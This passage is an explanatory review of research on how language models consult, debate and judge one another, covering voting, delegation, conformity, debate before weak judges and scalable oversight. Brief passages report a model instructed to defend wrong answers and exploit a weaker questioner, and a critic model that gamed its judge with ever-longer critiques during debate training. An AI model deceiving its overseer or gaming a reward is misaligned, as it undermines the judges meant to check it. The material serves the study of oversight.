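Models can also discuss a question before voting, with no outside judge to pick the winner. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced a well-known version in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Three copies of ChatGPT answered a question, then read each other's answers and revised their own over two rounds. On 100 school mathematics problems, a single copy was right 77% of the time, a vote without discussion 81%, and the group with discussion 85%. With so few problems, the 4-point gain over voting could easily be chance. On arithmetic, discussion had a clearer advantage over voting, 82% to 69%.

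Discussion also requires more answers from the models than a single vote among three. Huang and colleagues, whose self-correction experiments appear above, compared the two methods using the same number of answers. With nine GPT-3.5 answers per school mathematics problem, discussion solved 83.0% of the problems correctly and a simple vote solved 88.2%.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) similarly found that voting alone accounted for most of the gains that earlier work had credited to discussion across seven benchmarks. They explain this with a mathematical model in which agents move towards right and wrong beliefs in proportion to how widely the group already holds each one. A round of discussion then makes the group more unanimous but no more accurate, because the average belief in the right answer stays the same.

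*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) also cites several studies that identify correlated errors as the limit on multi-agent systems. Chen extends the upper limit of 1 − β to discussion, provided the group settles on an answer one of its members already gave.

That condition may not hold. A model might notice a mistake in another's working and reach an answer that no model started with. Discussion can also help if the models begin with different information, as in the example of Alice and Bob. Copies of one model that have read the same question have no such information to exchange, though one copy may still point out a miscalculation that the others can check.

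## Do models ask for help when they need it and trust advice to the right degree?

Every consultation takes time and money, and an adviser can also lead an actor to replace a right answer with a wrong one. An actor could reduce both problems by consulting only when its own answer is likely to be wrong, but to do that it needs a usable signal that its answer may be wrong.

### What an error signal is worth

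Suppose an actor is right on 70 of 100 questions, its adviser is right on 85, and the actor uses whatever answer it receives. If the actor asks about 30 questions chosen at random, then on average the adviser gets 25.5 of them right and the actor gets 49 of the other 70 right, for a total of 74.5.

If the actor instead asks about exactly the 30 questions it would get wrong, it keeps its 70 right answers and adds the ones the adviser gets right. An adviser that is right on 85% of those 30 adds 25.5 right answers, while one that is right on only half of them, because both models find the same questions hard, adds 15.

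| Questions the actor asks about | Adviser right on 85% of the actor's errors | Adviser right on 50% of the actor's errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 70 |
| 30 at random | 74.5 | 74.5 |
| 30, of which it would get 18 wrong | 83.5 | 79 |
| Exactly the 30 it would get wrong | 95.5 | 85 |
| All 100 | 85 | 85 |

The third row shows an imperfect signal. In the middle column, the adviser corrects 15.3 of the 18 errors but changes 1.8 of the 12 right answers to wrong ones.

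In the column where the adviser is as accurate on the questions the actor gets wrong as on the rest, asking only when a perfect signal indicates an error gives 10.5 more right answers than asking about everything. In the column where the two models share errors, it takes 70 fewer consultations but gives no more right answers, because the adviser correctly answers every question the actor does.

### Passing questions to a teammate

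*How Self-Aware Are LLMs?*, an interim research report, tested whether models can choose which questions to delegate. In its Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or hands it to a teammate, aiming to maximise the pair's correct answers. The experimenters never asked for a confidence score, because a model might just produce one that sounds appropriate.

Each model first answered the questions alone as a baseline. The game prompt then included an earlier round in which the model and its teammate had answered other questions from the same set, with the teammate's answers marked right or wrong. A model that can recognise its weak points should be more accurate on the questions it keeps than on the full set.

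On GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, six of nine models were significantly more accurate on the questions they kept, typically by about 25 percentage points. For two of these models, the experimenters could also measure how widely the model spread its probability over the four options in the baseline test. A one-standard-deviation increase in that spread multiplied the odds of delegating by about 5 for Grok 3 and 8 for a GPT-4 model. The spread predicted delegation better than the correctness of the baseline answer did, which suggests that an internal signal of uncertainty influenced the choice.

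Part of the effect came from surface features. In one analysis, the model delegated more of the questions that people had rated difficult, even though its accuracy did not vary with those ratings. After adjusting for such features, the odds that a model would delegate a question were still about 2 to 5 times higher if it had got the question wrong than if it had got it right, among models that did well in the game.

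The evidence was much weaker on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions without answer options, where the same models gained little or nothing. They did better when the prompt also showed which of their own earlier answers had been right, but in their comments they gave that record as the reason for their choices. Claude Sonnet 3.5 tended to pass on questions whose answer was a person, although it was about as accurate on those as on the rest. Its choices still followed its own errors after adjustment for these cues, while Grok 3's did not quite.

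Asking for a library function's new name is closer to SimpleQA, because the actor can't recognise the answer in a list of options. Accuracy on the questions a model answers itself is also an incomplete measure of how well it delegates, because the model could raise it by keeping only a few easy questions and passing the rest to a poor teammate.

### Paying to test a partner

An actor can also accept some cost to find out how reliable its partner is. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, gave seven models 324 scenarios, each with three decisions about whether to rely on a partner, check its work, help it or replace it. The prompt stated how likely the partner was to succeed, what each action cost and what feedback it would produce. A program could therefore calculate the best choice at each step, the one with the lowest expected cost, assuming the best choices afterward.

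In one scenario, a model assigns three jobs. It can delegate each job to a partner for free or pay for a guaranteed backup, but using the backup reveals nothing about the partner. For each kind of job, the partner has a 70% chance of being in a good state. It succeeds 90% of the time in that state and 30% of the time otherwise. The third job is the same kind as the first, but a software change between them may alter the partner's state.

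| Result of delegating the first job | Partner's chance of success on the third job | Expected loss from delegating it | Backup fee | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 73.5% | 3.18 | 3.50 | Delegate |
| Failure | 51% | 5.88 | 3.50 | Backup |

Delegating the small first job has an expected total cost of 6.63, compared with 7.54 for starting with the backup. Besides this saving, delegating gives the model information it can use in a higher-cost decision.

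A test is worth its fee only if the result can improve the decision by more than the fee. In 74 of the scenarios, the model could first test one of two partners, and one of them might later be replaced. Testing was a mistake in 32 of these scenarios and the best choice in 42.

| Model | Unnecessary tests bought (of 32) | Of those, tests with no benefit even if free | Useful tests skipped (of 42) |
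|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14 | 8 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 12 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29 | 18 | 2 |

Together, the models bought 108 unnecessary tests in 224 opportunities. In 61 of these cases, the test could give the model more information about its partner but could not reduce the model's later costs. An actor makes the same mistake if it pays to test its only adviser when it would follow the advice whatever the result.

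Other tests reduced later losses, but by less than they cost. In one scenario, a test costing 0.30 reduced later losses by an average of 0.046, and six of the seven models bought it. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't, and it made all three decisions correctly in 97% of the 324 scenarios.

### Colleagues who give unreliable information

Chu and Huang state in their prompts how often a partner fails, but an actor usually has to notice a bad reply without that information. *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 decisions that required records held by several other agents. In one task, the model had to find out whether any of three candidates qualified to run a mine and, if one did, calculate that person's relocation package. The job required at least 12 years of underground experience and a background clearance from March 2026.

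Only one candidate, Marcus Vance, qualified. The experimenters made one colleague's first reply unreliable in one of three ways:

- In the wrong-context version, the colleague reported that Vance had failed the April check, although he had passed the March one.
- In the incomplete version, the colleague gave his experience as between 5 and 30 years instead of 17.
- In the missing version, the colleague did not reply.

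The model could get the right record by following up with a suitable question. These are the percentages of tasks that some of the models solved:

| Model | Reliable colleagues | Wrong context | Incomplete | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7 | 90.7 | 95.7 | 95.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.3 | 74.1 | 88.5 | 99.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7 | 45.8 | 77.0 | 97.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 92.6 | 14.5 | 73.8 | 89.3 |
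| Qwen3.8 27B | 77.5 | 7.7 | 47.5 | 76.1 |

Most models recovered well when a reply was missing, which is easy to notice. Plausible replies about the wrong month hurt performance far more. Claude Opus 5 followed up in 90.8% of these wrong-context tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in only 46.6%, although Sol had been almost perfect in Chu and Huang's scenarios. Calculating how far to rely on a partner whose reliability is known seems to be a different skill from noticing that a reply doesn't answer the question.

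The actor could catch the mistake in the mine example without outside knowledge, because the reply had April where the task had March. A confident error such as a made-up function name doesn't contradict the task in this way, so these tasks are easier than many real consultations.

A general warning hardly helped. When Huang, Zhang et al. told four of the weaker models that some colleagues might be unreliable, accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points in any version with a single unreliable colleague. Specific guidance worked better in the wrong-context tasks, where four of six models came close to their normal accuracy when the experimenters pointed out the faulty reply, explained the problem and told them what to ask.

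### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

An actor that already has an answer can mishandle advice by giving up a right answer for a wrong one, or by keeping a wrong answer when the adviser is right. Measuring only one of these failures can be misleading, because an actor that ignored all advice would never make the first mistake.

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, measured both in 23 open models. Each model answered alone, then again after reading scripted replies from other models. The questions came from GPQA, SimpleQA and MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects.

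| Failure | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a right answer for one model's wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Gives up a right answer when four models agree on a wrong one | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Does not adopt a right answer that all the other models give | 40.4% | 30.0% | 5.7% |

The models were easiest to mislead where they were least able to check an answer. On SimpleQA, they adopted almost any answer the others agreed on, right or wrong. Across the 57 MMLU subjects, they gave in to a wrong group more often where their accuracy was lower (correlation −0.92). *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) likewise found that each model tended to conform most on the tasks that were hardest for it.

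Some of the right answers were lucky guesses, which a model may drop easily when contradicted. Hussain and Nielbo therefore also looked at only the right answers that a model had kept when one other model contradicted it. Four models agreeing on a wrong answer still overturned 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

Telling a model to be more careful mainly shifted it from abandoning right answers to keeping wrong ones. On MMLU, an instruction to reflect raised the share of right answers that models kept by 7.9 percentage points but lowered the share of wrong answers they corrected by 15.3 points.

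Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the adviser is right. Take the actor that is right on 70 of 100 questions, and suppose these rates also apply to a single adviser whose errors are independent of the actor's. If the adviser is right 85% of the time, the instruction would preserve about one right answer but prevent about four corrections. It would help only if the adviser were right less than about 55% of the time. For the same reason, Anthropic's suggested prompt for its advisor tool, which leans towards accepting advice, makes sense when the adviser is strong.

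Reasoning before answering reduced both failures on the MMLU subjects where a model can often work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics. The share of right answers that the models kept rose by 7.2 points, and the share of wrong answers that they corrected rose by 9.6 points. On subjects that depend on recall, neither share changed significantly. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects into these two groups after seeing the overall pattern, but a rater who knew nothing about the results classified 56 of the 57 the same way.

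### Do confidence and claimed expertise make advice more persuasive?

Hussain and Nielbo tested the effect of confidence by varying how sure groups of four models sounded while giving the same wrong answer. When the group merely stated the answer, the models being tested adopted it on 22.8% of the MMLU questions they had got right. The rate fell to 18.6% when the group claimed to be certain and rose to 24.9% when it gave a one-line reason. On SimpleQA, the corresponding rates were 71.0%, 58.3% and 74.2%.

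Claims of certainty therefore made wrong advice less persuasive. The experiment varied certainty only for wrong advice, so it doesn't show whether models also rejected correct advice more often when it sounded certain. If they did, the lower figures would reflect a general distrust of confident-sounding advice, not better judgment.

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) measured both failures while varying an adviser's apparent authority. Four small open models read answers from six simulated colleagues, one of whom sometimes had a title such as "team leader". In mixed groups, three colleagues gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

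| Colleagues' answers | Right answers given up, no title | Right answers given up, one title | Wrong answers not corrected, no title | Wrong answers not corrected, one title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 15.6% | 20.6% | 67.3% | 69.6% |
| All the same wrong answer | 62.9% | 65.0% | – | – |
| All the right answer | – | – | 48.5% | 46.0% |

In mixed groups, adding a job title made both failures more common. In unanimous groups, it made models slightly more likely to follow the group, whether the group was right or wrong. A job title is only a rough indicator of expertise, since a team leader may know little about geometry. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) tested more relevant labels by attributing the same information to friends, human experts or other language models, and found that human experts influenced models more than other language models did.

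Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. They found that, compared with a mixed group, a group that agreed on a wrong answer raised harmful changes by 47 points, while a group that agreed on the right answer raised helpful changes by only 19. But the right answer already had three votes in the mixed group and each wrong answer had at most one, so unanimity added three votes for the right answer and at least five for the wrong one. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, models adopted right answers from a unanimous group more often than wrong ones on all three benchmarks.

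In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then showed them an answer from a fictional adviser with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. An ideal reasoner should switch to the adviser's answer only if the adviser's stated accuracy is higher than the reasoner's confidence in its first answer.

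Gemma 3 12B switched far too readily when the experimenters hid its first answer:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch if confidence is below | Usually switched if confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Gemma changed many of its answers when an adviser with 50% accuracy disagreed, even though such an adviser is no better than a coin toss on a two-option question. On average, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it by roughly the right amount.

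Opposing advice changed Gemma's choice in 39% of cases when the model could see its own first answer, compared with 85% when it could not. Seeing the answer increased Gemma's confidence in it even when the adviser supplied no information. So whether an actor writes down an answer before consulting can affect which of the two failures is more likely, even if the advice is identical.

### Learning from past advice

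Feedback helps models choose between partners. Every model in the Delegate Game passed more questions to its teammate when the teammate had a better record. Chu and Huang showed models pairs of histories that differed in one respect, such as whether the partner's previous job had succeeded. In all 36 pairs, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its choice when the evidence warranted a change and otherwise kept it, but it chose the best action for both histories in only 31.

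One of Sonnet's mistakes was choosing contracts that were too cautious. After a partner succeeded, it paid for a contract that rewarded performance when the ordinary one was best. After a partner failed, it paid for a guaranteed result when the performance contract was best. It was right to become more cautious after a failure.

Giving models the exact odds that a partner was reliable did not consistently solve this problem. In 24 scenarios, the odds led GPT-6 Luna to correct four of its six mistakes but make three new ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight mistakes but made five new ones.

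A record shows how often an adviser is right, but not which of its next answers will be wrong.

Sometimes a model never gets feedback because it chooses actions that hide it. In one scenario, a model could follow one adviser's route or reserve the routes of two advisers. Reserving both had a slightly lower cost at first (1.837 instead of 1.860), but revealed only whether at least one route had worked. Following one adviser showed whether that adviser was right, which lowered the expected cost over all three decisions from 9.28 to 8.68.

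Across 15 scenarios with this kind of choice, Claude Haiku 4.5 took the immediate saving every time, Sonnet 5 took it 14 times, and GPT-5.6 Sol never took it. But in seven related scenarios where the same kind of information came from an explicit audit, Sonnet paid for the audit every time. Sonnet seems to value information when an option is labelled as a check, but to overlook information it could get from ordinary work.

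When nobody can check a task, the actor gets no feedback, whatever it does. If it starts out trusting a poor adviser or distrusting a good one, it has no results it can use to correct this.

The actor can still measure how often an adviser agrees with it, but agreement also rises when the two make the same errors. If the opening example used yes-or-no questions, the adviser that shares the actor's errors would agree with it on 85 of the 100 and the other adviser on only 64, even though the first corrects fewer of the actor's mistakes.

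## What can stand in for a check when the answer cannot be tested?

An actor that cannot test an answer may still be able to test the adviser by asking questions that the adviser could keep answering correctly only if its claim were true. Computer scientists call this an interactive proof, in which a checker with limited abilities questions a more capable party without having to trust it.

Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend claims that they have different colours. She holds them behind her back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, the friend can answer correctly every time. If the colours are the same, he has to guess, and his chance of being right in all n rounds is (1/2)ⁿ, or 1/1024 for ten rounds.

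She doesn't need to see the colours because she knows the answer to her own question. The method fails if the friend can glimpse the swap. It also proves only that he can tell the balls apart, so he could pass by noticing a scratch on one of them.

For ten correct replies, the acceptance formula has s = 1 and f = 1/1024. Even a claim with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true beforehand has about a 50% chance after passing.

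The actor that asked about `load_file` has no equivalent question to ask, because it doesn't know the right answer. It could ask about other renamed functions whose new names it knows. That would help it estimate how often the adviser is right about renamed functions, but not whether the adviser is right about `load_file`.

### Which claims allow such challenges?

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when a person with limited time can question a language model in this way. The claim must be definitely true or false, and each challenge must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model replies. The model's explanations can help the person decide what to check, but they don't count as evidence.

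One of their examples is the claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as "Lee's keynote must not overlap with Lee's panel", then picks one at random and compares the relevant entries with the original records. If there are J requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, each random pick has at least a 1/J chance of exposing the problem.

Other claims allow stronger challenges. Suppose a model claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives C. Freivalds' test picks a random list r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes much less work than multiplying A by B. If any number in C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time.

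| Claim | Chance that one challenge exposes a false claim | Passes needed to get false acceptance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| The two balls differ | 1/2 | 5 |
| A × B = C | At least 1/2 | 5 |
| A schedule meets 100 requirements | At least 1/100 | 299 |

In the schedule example in the last row, an organiser with time for 299 random checks could instead go through the whole list almost three times. Random challenges save work only when a single error affects a large share of the possible challenges, as it does in the first two rows. Most advice is more like the schedule, because one wrong sentence leaves the others unchanged. With advice, there is also often no complete list of things to check.

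People also make mistakes when they check. If a correctly performed check passes a false claim with probability q, and the person performs it correctly with probability c, a false claim passes with probability at most

1 − c(1 − q).

With c = 0.9, the schedule needs 332 passes instead of 299. A longer review also gives the person more chances to reject a true claim by mistake.

Zhang and colleagues calculate an example in which a person checks a matrix product either by multiplying the matrices in full, which is exact but demanding, or by running five easier random tests. The tests lower the limit on false acceptance from 6.2% to 3.3% but raise the limit on false rejection from 6.2% to 8.9%. These limits depend on levels of human reliability that Zhang and colleagues assumed rather than measured.

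The experiments used only language models. One model gave an answer, and another questioned that model freely and then decided whether to accept the answer. The questioner had no checks with guaranteed rates of detecting errors. In the table, an answer counts as accepted only if the questioner accepted it and the first model never changed it.

| Answering model | Questioner | Questions | Right answers accepted (s) | Wrong answers accepted (f) | s/f |
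|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 66.9% | 14.9% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 54.2% | 4.4% | 12.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 25.0% | 32.1% | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 73.5% | 36.9% | 2.0 |

Haiku's acceptance was useful evidence that an answer was right on GPQA, but on the harder exam Haiku accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones, possibly because it lacked the knowledge to recognise a bad reply. When the experimenters told Sonnet to defend wrong answers to the GPQA questions, Haiku accepted 6.1% of them. When they also told Sonnet to exploit a weaker questioner, Haiku accepted 9.1%, but a difference this small could be due to chance.

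### Debate before a less informed judge

People have also gained from questioning an unreliable adviser. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who could chat with a model gave better answers than either the model or the people alone. But a person or model that doesn't know what to ask may need someone else to look for faults.

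In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a less informed judge picks one, whereas in the group discussions covered earlier the models settle on an answer themselves. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* describes an early test in which two models took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak judge. The judge identified the digit 89% of the time, compared with 59% when it saw random pixels.

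In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. They compared it with consultancy, in which the judge can question a single model that argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time.

| Help for the judge | Model judges right | Human judges right |
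|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. The experimenters told judges to trust only verified quotations. This is a small external check, because judges don't have to take a debater's word for what the story contains. A verified quotation can still mislead out of context, but in a debate the opponent can quote the surrounding text. Consultants had the same tool, so verification alone can't explain why debate did better than consultancy.

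Judges became more accurate when the debaters were made more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. An actor with a single adviser is in a situation more like consultancy than debate, although an ordinary adviser chooses which answer to defend.

Debate helped less when the judge had the same information as the debaters. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions, and found that it beat consultancy on all of them. But debate clearly improved on the judge answering alone only when the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. On the other tasks, it gave a small advantage or none. Much of the earlier gain may therefore have come from giving the judge missing evidence, not from helping the judge reason.

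When the consultant could choose which answer to defend, judges found it equally convincing whether it chose the right or the wrong one. With an opponent present, judges resisted wrong answers much better but accepted right ones a little less often.

### When does a critic help?

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let a model propose and defend an answer, then added a critic that could agree or disagree. A weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The table shows how much the critic raised the judge's score on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

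| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Visual puzzles | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Visual puzzles | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two results are indistinguishable from zero, and a simpler prompt reduced the first to 7.3 points. The critic helped when it was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Adding a critic made gpt-oss-20B check less. The share of its correct verdicts that involved checking fell from 67–82% to 16–31%.

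One critique gave nearly all the benefit, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable. An actor may therefore do almost as well by asking a second adviser to criticise an answer once as by holding a full debate. But the judges in these tasks could often test a criticism themselves, for example by working through an input on which the program would fail. The experiment used only five pairs of models and no open-ended questions, so it doesn't show that a critic helps when the judge has nothing to test.

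*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment that included people as judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about ten little-known scientific and technological topics. The researchers chose judges so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. Each judge picked one of two statements before and after the debate.

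Human accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) to 57.6% (53 of 92) with debate, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The rise with debate is statistically significant, but the 95% interval for the final accuracy is roughly 47% to 68%, so people may have done no better than guessing at random. Because the group started below 50%, some of the improvement could come from people abandoning a wrong belief without learning which statement was right.

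Among model judges given no prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%.

Debate can also stand in for an answer key during training. A model trained to satisfy a weaker judge may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its scores rise while its answers get worse. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with and without a critic, and used the answer key only to measure the results.

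| Training signal | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weak judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the weak judge and the answer key. Accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling as training continued. This matters more because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

In early runs without a word limit, the critic also exploited the judge by writing longer and longer critiques. It won almost every time, whether or not the answer was right. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for a complicated objection.

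All of these tests used questions with accepted answers, because researchers need those answers to score the judges. Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Quanta Magazine that the results might not carry over to questions with grey areas.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate is supposed to favour the truth because an honest debater can point out the flaw in a false argument, but this can fail when the flaw is hard to find. Suppose one side argues in 1,000 steps that a bridge design is safe, and one step is wrong. The opponent has good reason to think the design is unsafe but can't find the faulty step. Even the side making the argument may not know where it is.

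The opponent can only tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere. If the judge accepts that objection, a dishonest opponent can use it against any sound argument, but if the judge rejects it, a long enough false argument wins. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

An opponent can sometimes refute the conclusion without finding the flaw. The critics in the programming experiment by Elasky and colleagues could give an input on which the program failed, without identifying the faulty line. Similarly, a bridge engineer could test a model of the design. This approach works best when somebody can test the conclusion's consequences, so it helps least when nobody can, which is when the judge most needs the debate.

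Another reply is prover-estimator debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed in 2025. It changes the rules of debate so that one side divides its argument into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The second side can then express doubt without finding the error. The mathematical guarantee covers only arguments whose conclusions would not change if those estimates were off by a very small amount.

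Random checking does not require either side to know where the flaw is, but it is inefficient here. If exactly one of the 1,000 steps is wrong, even a judge who recognises the flaw on sight needs nearly 3,000 random picks with replacement to have a 95% chance of finding it, compared with 1,000 checks to read every step once.

### Do justifications help readers recognise errors?

Advisers usually give reasons with their answers, and an actor may treat convincing reasons as a substitute for a check. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measure whether a justification helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones, a quality they call error verifiability. A reader judges each answer without its justification, and the same or another reader judges it with the justification. The researchers then sort the answers into four groups:

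- right answers that the reader judged correctly without the justification
- right answers that the reader misjudged without it
- wrong answers that the reader judged correctly without it
- wrong answers that the reader misjudged without it

The score is how often readers who see the justification reach the correct verdict, averaged over the four groups. Random judging scores 0.5 and perfect judging scores 1. If a model is right on 90% of answers, a reader who accepts everything reaches the correct verdict on 90% of them. That reader scores only 0.5, because they judge every answer correctly in the two groups of right answers and every answer incorrectly in the two groups of wrong ones.

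In the human study, 19 students judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. Each figure comes from about 150 judgements, so the difference is about four judgements and could easily be chance. The study found no evidence that the justifications helped these students, who could already work through many of the problems themselves.

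Zhu and colleagues used language models as readers in the larger experiments, after finding that the models' verdicts agreed moderately with the students'. More accurate models did not write more useful justifications. Tulu3.1-8B, a small open model, became much more accurate on school mathematics during training. But after a stage that taught it to write answers people prefer, readers who saw its justifications caught only 60% of the wrong answers they had missed without the justifications, down from 72%. More fluent writing may have made the errors harder to notice.

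The researchers then rewrote justifications without changing the answers:

| Change to the justification | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Clearer steps, formal wording or simpler language | Lower in every case on school mathematics, mixed elsewhere |
| Hedging where the model was least confident | Usually less than 0.02 higher, about the same as hedging everything |
| Comparing the answer with other attempts and marking disagreements | 0.02 to 0.08 higher in mathematics, no consistent gain on factual questions |
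| Having a stronger model check each claim and marking the errors | 0.03 to 0.09 higher on factual questions |

The two methods that worked added information from outside the original justification. In the last row, however, the fact-checker was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its verdict is not an external check and could repeat the adviser's error. A reader who sees a claim marked "incorrect" may also just be deferring to the stronger model.

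### Splitting a recommendation into claims

A model can get more reliable help from an adviser by checking each claim against a record or a calculation. Suppose the model is helping a bakery choose a delivery van on a three-year lease, and the adviser recommends an electric van over a diesel one. The adviser says the electric van costs £80 a month more to lease but saves 8p a mile in fuel, so at 2,000 miles a month the bakery would be £80 a month better off. It also says that the van can cover the longest delivery round and that the city will probably start charging diesel vans.

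| Claim | How the actor can check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The lease costs £80 a month more | The two written quotes | Correct |
| Fuel costs 8p a mile less | Consumption figures and current prices | Correct |
| The bakery drives 2,000 miles a month | Mileage records | Wrong: it drives 1,250 |
| The bakery saves £80 a month | 1,250 × £0.08 − £80 | Wrong: it saves £20 |
| The van can cover the longest round | Route records and a winter range test | Correct |
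| The city will charge diesel vans | No record can settle this yet | Open |
| The change is worth the trouble | Only the owner can say | Open |

Over three years, the bakery would save £2,880 at the adviser's mileage but only £720 at the real mileage. If the owner would need to save at least £1,500 to accept the disruption of changing vans, that is £780 too little. The decision now depends on the possible charge, which hardly mattered under the adviser's figures.

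Suppose the charge would cost £100 a month and could only begin after the first year. Avoiding it would save another £2,400. The electric van is worth leasing if the chance of the charge is above 780/2,400, or 32.5%. The actor has reduced a vague recommendation to one forecast and one preference, and knows how likely the charge must be to change the decision.

Splitting advice into separate claims doesn't reveal what the adviser left out, such as the cost of installing a charger. A claim can also match a record and still be false if the record is wrong. Small errors also add up. If the actor judges each of five claims correctly 95% of the time, independently, it gets all five right only 77% of the time. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw just one step of an argument. The judgements varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

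### When should an adviser decline to answer?

An adviser could decline to predict the diesel charge. This is more useful than withdrawing the whole recommendation, because the bakery can still use the claims that the actor has checked. The actor also learns which part still needs a judgement.

Abstention lowers the error rate only if doubtful answers are more likely to be wrong. In the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues, this held for human judges. After the debate, 61.3% of answers were right, counting both the people who judged alone and those who later discussed the debate. Keeping only answers with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised this to 75.0%, but left 27.6% of the answers. The accuracy of a system that abstains means little without the share of questions it answered, since a system that answers almost nothing can look very accurate.

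Grading can encourage abstention. Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and "I don't know" scores zero. The threshold of c/(1 + c) from the retry calculations applies here with c = 3, so an adviser should answer only if its chance of being right is above 75%. Kalai and colleagues, who criticize ordinary grading for rewarding guesses, propose stating the threshold in the question so that a model can adjust how cautiously it answers.

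The penalty works on guesses that the adviser recognises as guesses. Take an invented set of 100 questions:

| Type of question | Number | Adviser's confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts | 50 | 98% | 49 | 1 |
| Guesses | 30 | 20% | 6 | 24 |
| Learned misconceptions | 20 | 95% | 2 | 18 |

If the adviser answers everything, 57% of its answers are right. With a 75% threshold, it withholds the guesses, and 51 of its remaining 70 answers (73%) are right. But it still gives all 18 wrong answers that come from misconceptions, with a stated confidence of 95%. The actor may now trust those answers more because the adviser declines other questions.

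Training that penalises wrong answers could eventually make the adviser less confident about misconceptions, but somebody must first mark those answers wrong, which requires questions with known answers. The caution the adviser learns this way can carry over to the diesel charge, but the method can't grade its forecast today.

### Scoring forecasts after the event

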